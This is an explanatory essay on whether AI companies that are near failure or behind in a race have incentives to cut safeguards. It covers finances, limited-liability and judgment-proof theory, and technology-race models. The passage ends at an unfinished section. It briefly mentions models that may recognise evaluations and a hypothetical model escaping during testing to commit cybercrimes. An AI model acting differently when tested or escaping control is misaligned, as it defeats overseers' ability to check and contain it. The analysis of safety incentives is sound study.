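# AI Companies Near Failure or Behind in the Race: The Incentive to Gamble on Safety

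## How an AI company can fail, and what gambling on safety would mean

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known independent ones; Google and Meta run similar labs inside much larger businesses. The work costs billions of dollars a year, and the firms compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. Some may run out of money, lose their independence or fall too far behind to compete.

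A developer in that position may have a reason to gamble on safety, which means cutting safeguards or releasing a poorly understood system, accepting a higher risk of serious harm for a better chance of surviving or winning the race. Safeguards are the testing, monitoring, security and release limits meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep a valuable company, but if it fails, they lose a company they were about to lose anyway, and other people bear the rest of the damage.

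### Where the money goes

AI developers spend most of their money on computing power, which comes from specialised chips in data centres and is often rented from cloud companies. They need the chips both to train models and to run them for customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations, including $7.33 billion on computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue was almost $4.6 billion, which left an operating loss of about $8 billion.

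Such losses can last for years because a developer has to train a model before it can sell it, and by the time the sales arrive it is already paying for a larger successor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI projects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, against $856 billion for computing and $262 billion of other costs, a shortfall of $278 billion. Computing alone would cost more than the company takes in. The projections come from a company presentation that the Financial Times saw. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relayed later reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

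Heavy losses bring a company near failure when new money stops before revenue has caught up. Until then, investors who expect revenue to catch up will pay for the gap. They gave OpenAI $122 billion in March 2026, although CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reported that this money would run out by 2028. A company's finances can also change quickly. Anthropic earned an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and its flotation that November raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

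Safeguards draw on the same funds. Anthropic told prospective investors that its safety efforts were "resource-intensive" and that it had to divide limited money between computing power, expensive staff and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Safety's share of computing power looks modest where a figure exists. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Delay probably costs more than computing power, because testers need a finished or nearly finished model to look for dangerous abilities, and customers cannot buy it while they look. Anthropic also said that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue.

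Release limits reduce sales more directly, since they block some requests and shut out some customers. Occasionally they delay a whole product. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. If Anthropic's 6% is typical, a desperate developer that abandoned its safeguards would therefore free only a little computing power. It would gain more from releasing earlier and having more paying customers.

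### Three threats

The most familiar way to fail is to run out of cash when nobody will lend to the company or invest in it. AI developers run a particular risk because many of their infrastructure costs are fixed while their customers pay by use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlighted Anthropic's own warning that slower growth could strain its ready cash and make defaults more likely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel, against some $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Anthropic's bonds were rated one notch below investment grade. OpenAI had no rating from the major agencies, which made borrowing expensive, and in December 2026 it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, Dina reported. Neither company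 looks close to bankruptcy on these figures, but Character.AI, a far smaller chatbot company, filed for it in October 2026, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth. Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested and no more. An example shows how the two work together:

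A developer with assets of $4 billion and debts of $6 billion is insolvent, so a sale today would leave nothing for the shareholders who put in $10 billion. If its next model causes $50 billion of damage, the shareholders lose nothing more, and most of the victims receive no compensation.

Lawyers call a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause judgment-proof.

A developer can also lose its independence while it can still pay its bills. A larger company may buy it outright, or may hire its founders and best researchers, license its technology and leave the rest behind. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* calls the second arrangement a "reverse acquihire" and counts at least six since early 2024. In one of them, Google paid $2.4 billion and hired the top executives of Windsurf, a coding start-up. Another firm, Cognition, then bought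 what remained. Character.AI's two founders returned to Google in the same kind of deal. Its employees took over ownership of the company, which had about 70 people, and it stopped developing its own models and switched to openly released models from other firms.

It is harder to say when a company has fallen permanently behind. The laggard, the developer behind in a technology race, may have plenty of cash and a full staff, but the leader's models are better and the gap does not close. Customers can leave quickly. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times noted that neither was bound by a long-term contract. A lead might also grow if the best models help to build the next ones. In the commentator thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors,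 and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Executives who believe something like this will see second place as final. Anthropic's published policy already allows for this fear. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes a 2026 revision under which the company would delay a dangerous model only while it believed that it had a "significant lead".

One threat can lead to another. A company that falls behind loses sales while still having to pay for the computing it has contracted for, so it may run short of cash and then have to sell itself. But the threats put different people under pressure, as the table outlines.

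| | Running out of cash | Being bought or stripped of staff | Falling permanently behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Their shares, their control and often their posts | Control, though the buyer may pay them well and give them new posts | Influence over the technology; their shares keep some value |
| Shareholders | Usually the whole investment, since lenders come first | Anything that the price or licence fee does not cover | The growth that they paid for |
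| Lenders | The part of the loan that a sale of assets does not cover | Little if the buyer takes on the debt; more if an empty company keeps it | Little at first, while sales still cover the interest |
| Employees | Their jobs and the value of their shares | Those who stay behind lose most; those who move may gain | Part of the value of their shares, though they can join the leader |

Shareholders of a company that is running out of cash have almost nothing left to lose, so a long shot can look attractive to them. Its lenders would usually prefer an early sale, because the most they can get is repayment, however well the company recovers. Founders who expect a lucrative offer from Google have less reason to take a desperate risk than the colleagues they would leave behind.

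Much therefore depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A trust with no financial stake can generally elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register its shares for sale, describes both arrangements. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must by law balance owners' profit against a stated public purpose.

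### The forms a gamble could take

The most obvious way to gamble on safety is to shorten testing. A developer could drop some tests, or release on the planned date even if testing is unfinished. Even unhurried tests can miss a lot. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models may recognise an evaluation, which limits what the evaluation can establish, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. So a company that cuts a month of testing will not know how much risk it has taken on.

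Loosening release limits would bring in money soonest. These limits govern who may use a model and for what, and they include customer identity checks and automated filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. The limits already have gaps. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic listed filters that users get around and customer checks that vary with how a customer reaches the model. A firm short of revenue could set its filters to block less, or sell to everyone a model it had meant for a few vetted organisations.

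Weaker security saves money and spares researchers some inconvenience, and customers see no difference until something goes wrong. Whoever steals a model can run it without the developer's limits. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the threats Anthropic described include foreign states and people who apply for jobs under a false identity.

A developer could also use an untested model widely inside the company, for its own coding and research, long before releasing it to customers. This would suit a company that is behind, which needs faster research more than immediate sales. The risk is that the model's faults pass into the next model, where Anthropic expects them to be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted by CBS News. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they have no comparable way to see how it uses one internally, so they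 might never learn of this kind of gamble.

Economists call the general pattern "gambling for resurrection". The phrase became common in writing on the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when insolvent lenders put insured deposits into risky ventures, hoping to become solvent again.

### Shortage of money and ordinary haste

Companies can cut safeguards for different reasons, so a cut counts as a gamble only if the company could have kept the safeguards but dropped them because its prospects were poor.

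Some companies cannot afford safeguards. Their managers may want more testing but lack the money, in which case a loan would restore the testing. How a company spends its remaining money helps show whether it is short of funds or gambling. A developer that dismisses its security staff along with everyone else is short of funds. If it dismisses them and spends the savings on a larger training run, that looks much more like a gamble.

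Prosperous companies also hurry, because an earlier release brings more sales. Their continuation value, which is what the company is worth to its owners if it survives, is high, so a disaster would cost the owners a great deal, but these companies may still move fast. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering better models in order to justify their valuations and keep their customers. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier. The timing shows a quick pace at a company that did not need a rescue, though it is not evidence that Anthropic skipped a test.

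The three explanations lead to different expectations. If firms are gambling, safeguards should weaken as prospects worsen, even when there is still money for them. If firms are short of money, safeguards should shrink along with the rest of the budget. If haste is the cause, the problem should be worst when demand is strong, so a policy aimed at failing companies would miss most of it. New capital would fix a shortage and might discourage gambling by giving the owners something to lose, but it would do little about haste.

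Real companies mix these conditions. In late 2026 OpenAI forecast that its revenue would triple within a year, while it lost about $13.5 billion in a quarter and struggled to close a funding round. Its stated motives do not resolve the ambiguity, because its decision not to go public in 2026 fits more than one explanation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to concerns about AI safety, CNA reported. Some experts thought that worry about how the stock market would value such large losses also played a part, according to Tom's Hardware.

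Several kinds of evidence bear on whether firms gamble on safety. Economists use theory to work out when a gamble would benefit a firm. In laboratory experiments, researchers put volunteers in a losing position and record the risks they take, and statistical studies compare safety at distressed and healthy firms in other industries. AI companies' own policies and filings show what managers promise and fear, while cases show what particular developers did under pressure. None of this evidence shows the decision directly, because managers weigh safeguards against survival in private, and nobody can observe whether the same company would have tested for longer if it had had more money.

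## When limited liability makes the gamble pay

Economists have two explanations, both based on limited liability, of why a company's owners might take a risk that would be foolish if they bore all the losses. In the first, the losses fall on lenders, and in the second, on strangers whom the company harms and cannot compensate. The second can apply even to a developer with no debt.

### Losses that fall on lenders

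Risk-shifting means choosing riskier projects because owners keep the gains while creditors or outsiders bear much of the loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. They argued that nobody would lend on those terms because the entrepreneur would favour projects with an enormous payoff and very little chance of success. They compared the entrepreneur's position to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake.

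Suppose a developer owes $6 billion and must choose between two products. The cautious product will certainly bring in $7 billion. The risky one will bring in either $12 billion or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth $6 billion on average. After repaying the lenders, the owners keep $1 billion from the cautious product. The risky one leaves them $6 billion half the time, or $3 billion on average. They gain $2 billion on average by choosing the worse product, while the lenders' expected repayment falls from $6 billion to $3 billion.

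Jensen and Meckling's general rule fits in one line. Let S be the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and W the value of the whole firm, with 1 for the cautious choice and 2 for the risky one:

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (W₁ − W₂)

The owners gain what the lenders lose, minus any fall in the value of the firm. In the example, they gain $3 billion minus $1 billion, or $2 billion. Shares in an indebted company work like an option, because the owners can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, and will do so only if the company is worth more than it owes. Wider swings in the company's value therefore help the owners, even when the average stays the same.

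Lenders can anticipate this. Jensen and Meckling expected them to pay less for the debt or to insist on covenants, which are conditions in a loan or investment contract that give the financier new rights if they are breached. But covenants could never rule out every risky choice unless the lenders more or less ran the company themselves. These defences also help only people who bargain with the company in advance, which the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a developer's model has no chance to do.

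### Losses that fall on strangers

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) considers harm to strangers. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. His corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant only because it can lose no more than $100 million, and it may then spend too little on running it safely.

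In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses an amount of care that costs x. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H. An injurer whose assets y are less than H can pay at most y, so unless it is averse to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead and takes too little care. He proved that injurers with very few assets take no care and that, above a certain point, care rises with assets.

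Suppose an extra round of testing costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The testing prevents $200 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But it saves a developer worth $10 billion only $10 million in expected losses, so the developer skips it. The developer would have to be worth $50 billion for the testing to pay for itself.

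Shavell's model contains no lenders, so its result would be the same if the injurer's assets had come entirely from shareholders. This matters for AI developers because they have raised enormous sums by selling shares. A developer with little debt has less opportunity to exploit its lenders, but it may still be unable to pay for a disaster.

The law can create the same problem for a rich company. Dari Mattiacci (2003) traces judgment-proofness to an injurer's limited assets or to legal limits such as corporate limited liability. A wealthy parent could put its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary and lose only the subsidiary if the laboratory caused harm, unless a court "pierced the corporate veil" and made the parent pay. Shavell listed veil-piercing among the possible remedies, along with compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005) later modelled individuals and expected many, but not all, of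 his conclusions to hold for firms.

The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, so a careful company pays nothing. Shavell found that this sharper incentive leads some injurers to take full care even though they could not pay for all the harm. It works less well when nobody can say what due care would be. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, doubted that even the leading laboratories knew how to build safe systems.

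The larger the harm, the more developers are judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, concluded in mid-2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if they raised more money, and that most start-ups would go bankrupt. A year later, Anthropic's reserves would have easily covered $20 billion, though not $200 billion. Very small companies may be unable to pay even for ordinary mistakes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young firms that sell automated legal help to thousands of users and could not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

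In theory, the prospect of bankruptcy could instead lead a company to spend too much on care. If an accident would bankrupt the company, any money it has already spent on care is money that its victims can no longer collect, so care is partly free to the company. Trout attributes this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that the effect matters less as accidents become rarer. It should therefore do little to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

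### A worked example

Suppose a developer with no debt will be worth V = $10 billion to its owners if it survives and nothing if it fails. It can keep its safeguards and survive with probability s = 0.10. Or it can gamble, which brings a probability q = 0.05 of a disaster that destroys the company and does $200 billion of harm to other people. If there is no disaster, the gamble gives it a probability g = 0.30 of surviving. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works:

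- The safe course is worth sV = 0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion to the owners.
- The gamble is worth (1 − q)gV = 0.95 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $2.85 billion.

The gamble pays whenever (1 − q)g is greater than s. Here it makes the owners $1.85 billion better off on average, while the expected harm to everyone else is 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion. If the owners had to pay for all of that harm, the gamble would be worth minus $7.15 billion to them and they would refuse it.

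Suppose a healthy company is also worth $10 billion if it survives. With its safeguards in place, it has a 95% chance of surviving. If it gambles, it has a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys it, and a 97% chance of surviving if it avoids disaster. The safe course is worth $9.5 billion and the gamble $9.215 billion, so its owners decline. They already expect to keep the company, and the slightly better chance of survival doesn't make up for the risk of destroying it.

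For the failing company's owners, a 5% risk of catastrophe is worth taking if the gamble raises the company's chance of survival, assuming no disaster, from 10% to more than about 10.5%. If the gamble raises that chance to 30%, they should accept up to a two-in-three risk of disaster. They ignore the $200 billion in harm, so they would make the same choice if it were $2 trillion.

Good prospects reduce a company's incentive to gamble but don't always remove it, because even a healthy company could not pay for such a disaster. If the risk of disaster were 2% instead of 5%, the healthy company's owners would gain about $6 million by gambling, at an expected cost to others of $4 billion.

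As Trout explains it, the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric reached a similar result with a fuller model, which separates companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from accident claims from those that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits. Companies worried about claims may take more care than society needs, because they want to protect their future profits. Companies worried about profits take even less care than their lack of assets would predict, because money spent on care brings bankruptcy closer. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) found this kind of behaviour among American water polluters, whose discharges above permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached. But Evans and Gilpatric warned that the relation between assets and care may be irregular when a company stakes its future on one major launch, which fairly describes some AI developers.

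### The prospect of a sale

In the example so far, the owners get nothing if the company fails, but they may be able to sell what is left. Jensen and Meckling noted that owners can always sell a firm, whole or in pieces, and that a merger can avoid some of the costs of bankruptcy. Let F be what the owners receive if the company neither survives on its own nor causes a disaster. The safe course is then worth sV + (1 − s)F, and the gamble is worth (1 − q)[gV + (1 − g)F].

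| What the owners receive if the company fails | Value of the safe course | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 billion | $2.85 billion |
| $2 billion | $2.80 billion | $4.18 billion |
| $5 billion | $5.50 billion | $6.18 billion |
| $8 billion | $8.20 billion | $8.17 billion |
| $8 billion, or $9 billion after an impressive release | $8.20 billion | $8.84 billion |

The gamble stops paying only when F exceeds about $7.9 billion. Owners would receive the sale proceeds after an ordinary failure whether or not the company gambled, but a disaster would wipe those proceeds out. A higher price therefore gives the owners more to lose from a disaster. But the price has to reach 79% of what the company would be worth if it survived, which is a lot to expect for a business that has just failed. The bankrupt Character.AI, for instance, agreed to sell some of its assets for only $20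 million. Debt raises the required price further because lenders are paid first. A developer that owed $6 billion would have to sell for almost $14 billion to leave its shareholders $7.9 billion.

An offer to buy the company discourages the gamble much more if it expires. If the owners must accept $3 billion today or lose the offer, they should take it, since the gamble alone is worth only $2.85 billion. If the offer stays open, it can insure them against a failed gamble. They then do better to gamble first and sell only if that fails, which is worth about $4.85 billion.

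The hope of a sale can also give a developer a reason to rush. Buyers pay for technology and staff, and a striking new model is good evidence of the quality of both. In the last row of the table, a hurried release raises the sale price from $8 billion to $9 billion, and the gamble pays again. If the developer already had an $8 billion offer, a rise of about $45 million would be enough. A buyer could discourage this by asking how the developer tested the model. It has good reason to ask if it is taking over the whole company, including its liabilities, but less if it only hires the best staff and licenses the technology, as Google did with Windsurf, because most of the liabilities then stay with the original company.

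### What the decision-maker could lose

Limited liability protects an investor's other assets, but it does not protect an executive from prison, disgrace or remorse. Suppose the person who decides would suffer a personal loss worth L in a disaster. If no sale is in prospect, the gamble brings an expected gain of $1.85 billion and a 5% chance of losing L, so L must exceed $37 billion to deter the gamble.

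That figure is for someone who owns the whole company. A founder with 2% of the shares expects to gain only $37 million from the gamble, so a personal loss as bad as losing $740 million would deter them, and prison might well be that bad. Shavell suggested criminal penalties because people with too little money at stake may still fear prison. Civil courts can sometimes hold the owners personally liable too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies formed to answer for AI agents, stresses that limited liability is not the same as no liability. But an executive who expects to avoid blame will count only part of these losses.

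A founder who believed the gamble carried a 5% chance of dying in an AI disaster might refuse it even with bankruptcy a month away, since few people would accept that risk for money. But most disasters would not put the founder in that much danger. At $10 million a life, the figure AXRP gives for American regulators, $200 billion of harm corresponds to 20,000 deaths. In a large country, any particular executive would be very unlikely to be among them.

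Human extinction would certainly kill the founder too, but that gives the founder much too weak an incentive to avoid it. Weil answered the objection by saying that people do not weigh their own death as heavily as the law should make them weigh the deaths of eight billion people. If the risk of extinction is one in 100,000 and a life is valued at $10 million, the founder's own share of the risk is worth $100. The expected loss to the world is 80,000 deaths, or $800 billion, not counting future generations. Fear of dying may prevent very reckless gambles, but it does little to deter founders from taking small risks of extinction.

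Whether the founder takes the gamble also depends on what the founder believes. Trout (2024) argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. If the sole owner in the example thought the chance of disaster was 0.1%, the personal loss needed to deter the gamble would rise from $37 billion to about $2 trillion. A founder who expected a rival to take the same risk anyway would be even harder to deter.

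### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that the gamble improves the company's chance of survival, which may not be true. A rushed model can drive customers away through ordinary faults, without any disaster. Customers may also avoid a developer that looks likely to fail, however good its latest release. Jensen and Meckling noted that computer buyers depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software, and so care whether it stays in business. Companies that build their products on an AI model are in a similar position. Still, the gamble in the example needs to add only about half a percentage point to the odds of survival, and the decision depends on the managers' own estimate of those odds, which may be too hopeful if they are desperate. The assumption looks weakest for a company so short of cash that no release could bring in enough money in time.

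Another assumption is that customers do not pay for safety, but sometimes they do. Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a coding agent brings down a client's systems, the client can take its business elsewhere. If a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, the victims may never have been the developer's customers. Competition can encourage safety when customers are at risk and can judge how safe a product is, but it does not protect outsiders in this way. Companies competing for customers who can judge safety may even spend too much on it.

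A desperate developer therefore has reason to keep the safeguards its customers notice and cut the rest. It might keep testing whether its model gives reliable answers but stop testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some measures protect both customers and outsiders, such as good security, which can keep customers' data safe and stop thieves from copying the model. The argument is strongest for catastrophic harm to outsiders and considerably weaker for everyday product faults.

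Managers' interests may also differ from shareholders'. Grossman and Hart argued that managers who would lose their benefits in a bankruptcy have a reason to pursue profit, and Jensen and Meckling that such managers may avoid risking bankruptcy even when the risk would suit shareholders. This makes managers of a healthy company more cautious than shareholders would like, but when bankruptcy is already likely, gambling is a way to avoid it.

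The arithmetic supports this, because the condition for gambling, (1 − q)g > s, does not contain V, so the value of survival does not affect the choice, whoever is making it. Managers who own no shares and care only about keeping their jobs would make the same choice as the shareholders. The two groups differ in what they would have left after a failure and what they would lose in a disaster. A researcher whose next job would be 80% as good as the current one has no reason to gamble, but a chief executive who would never run another AI company has a strong reason to.

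Some founders care more about what their company does than about its share price. That could make them more careful, since they may feel harm to others as a personal loss. But a founder who believes the world will be safer if their company wins will also value its survival very highly. In the example, deterring the gamble takes a personal loss 3.7 times the value the decision-maker places on survival, so a founder who believes more strongly in the mission is harder to deter.

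## What models of technology races predict for the developer behind

The worked example above took the developer's odds of survival as given. In a race, those odds depend on rivals, who are weighing the same risks. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races, with different results on whether the laggard or the leader takes more risk. The results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about how bad it is to lose and whose mistakes can cause a disaster.

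### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

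The payoffs depend on enmity, e, which measures how bad a team finds a rival's win compared with a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applied the model to companies and noted that enmity might be low simply because coming first brought little advantage.

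Suppose two firms know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by going just below s − 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be about s − 0.2. If the laggard stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

s − 0.2 > (1 − e)s, which means s > 0.2/e.

To stay ahead, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has to keep its safety level down to 0.2/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the leader wins the race and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 could choose complete safety and still win.

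The leader therefore takes the risk, but only because the laggard threatens to cut safety and overtake it. The laggard never wins, so it never causes a disaster.

In this model, the threat of bankruptcy would raise a company's enmity. If a company will go bankrupt if it loses, its owners get nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so their enmity is 1 even if they admire the rival. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the laggard's. If the laggard runs short of money and its enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even if the leader's own finances are sound.

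All this assumes that cutting safety can close the gap. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster falls as capability matters more, relative to risk-taking, in deciding who wins the race. An AI developer might close a gap with the months saved by skipping testing, but probably not with the computing power saved, which would be small.

Firms could also make losing less painful by agreeing to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, a pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. If both firms in the example promised half of the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, their effective enmity would halve and the leader's safety would double to 0.8.

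### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model the laggard only threatens the leader, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, it can gamble and win. They model two states competing for a military or political advantage, though they think technology companies face similar pressures. In each period, a state can wait until it understands its technology better, deploy the most powerful version, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

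They found that the laggard gambles when enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it does not gamble unless it catches up. They compared the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

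A simplified version of the calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys now. Deploying wins the race with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the laggard still loses. If a win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, deploying is the better choice when

ew > (1 − e)d.

Suppose gambling gives the laggard a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, its expected gain from winning is 0.025 and its expected loss from disaster is 0.05, so it holds back. At an enmity of 0.9, the gain is 0.045 and the loss is 0.01, so it gambles. At an enmity of 1, any chance of winning is enough for it to gamble.

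In the full model the laggard can also wait and learn, which is why a very weak laggard holds back even when enmity is high. A state can usually wait, but a company with six months of cash cannot, so the simplified calculation describes a failing company better than the full model does. The finding that distant laggards hold back fits a company that is far behind but has plenty of cash. It is much less reassuring about a company that must raise money by a certain date.

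A laggard's willingness to gamble can also make the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues found that the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version of the technology to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

A small improvement in safety may raise the overall risk of disaster if it leads a laggard that was only just holding back to deploy. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back if its best version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, the laggard deploys, and the overall risk goes up. Larger improvements eventually bring the overall risk down.

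### The appeal of an uncertain project

A laggard can also gamble on the research itself. Suppose the leader's next model will score 100 on some measure of ability, while the laggard's current model scores 90. A dependable project would add 5 points. An unproven one has a 20% chance of adding 15 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds only 3 on average. The unproven project still gives the laggard a 20% chance of winning, whereas the dependable one would leave it at 95 and certain to lose. A leader would usually prefer the dependable project, because the leader wins if nothing unusual happens.

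Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. The economists Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral studied how two competing rivals choose it. In the example, a laggard 30 points behind would need a project with even higher variance, so the most distant laggard has the strongest reason to choose high variance. Stafford's distant laggard chooses low variance because it fears a disaster more than defeat. In the example, nothing is worse than losing, which is roughly the position of a failing company's owners.

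An uncertain project, such as an untried way of training a model, may fail without harming anyone outside the company. It becomes a gamble on safety if the possible results include serious harm to other people, or if the company skips tests to finish in time. So an investor who sees a struggling developer bet on a strange new method learns something about its willingness to take risks, but not much about its safeguards.

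### When everyone matches the most reckless

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found instead that no player takes more risk than another. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful and raise the player's chance of winning. A catastrophe harms everyone, and its probability depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen.

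A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens them. All players therefore choose the same restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on one choice and none can gain by changing its choice alone. How loose these restrictions can be depends only on the player that values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe. If winning depends strongly enough on having the more powerful technology, all players drop all restrictions, even if they value winning far less than avoiding a catastrophe.

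Polborn's result differs from Armstrong's because Polborn counted every developer's safety, not just the winner's. This seems closer to today's market, where several companies sell powerful models at once and any of them could cause serious harm. The assumption Armstrong and colleagues made, that only the winner's safety matters, suits a race that ends with one decisive system.

A developer near failure has little left to lose, so it may well be the most reckless player. If Polborn is right, one such company could bring the whole industry down to its own safety standard. But he assumed that looser restrictions always improve a player's chances. A leader that can win customers with a safer product, or that is too far ahead to worry about the failing firm, doesn't need to lower its standard to match.

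The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn found that the incentive to loosen restrictions can be strongest with two competitors, because with more, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins. If the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, his formula implies that this incentive is about a third weaker with five competitors than with two. On this view, if one of three developers failed, the other two could become more reckless.

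*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each firm divides its budget between speed and safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

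Their findings also bear on whether to rescue a developer that has fallen behind. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. New capital may therefore give a struggling developer something to lose, as the earlier example suggested, and still increase the industry-wide risk.

### Releasing first or learning from a rival

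A developer that is behind can benefit from watching what happens to the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that can each release a product now or spend a period testing it. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if the other follows. A release also reveals whether the product was safe, and because the firms use similar methods, each learns something about its own product from the other's.

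Choi and colleagues found that firms may release a product too early, because each wants the larger share of the market, or hold back too much, because each hopes the other will run the experiment. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, firms go from rushing to holding back too much. At still higher risk, even firms that cooperated would wait. Sometimes a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, which the economists call a fear of missing out.

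A solvent laggard can therefore wait, watch the leader's release and correct its own model. A firm that is running out of cash may not last long enough to use the lesson. It may also worry less about liability. In the simplest version of the model, with one firm and one period, the firm earns 1 from a safe product and pays L if the product is unsafe. If λ is the chance that it is unsafe, release pays when

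1 − λ > λL.

A company facing liability of four times its profit releases only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If it could pay damages equal to only half its profit, it releases at any chance below 67%. Choi and colleagues suggested setting liability high enough to align private and social incentives, but raising liability would not change the incentives of a lagging company that already could not pay in full.

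### What rivals can see of each other

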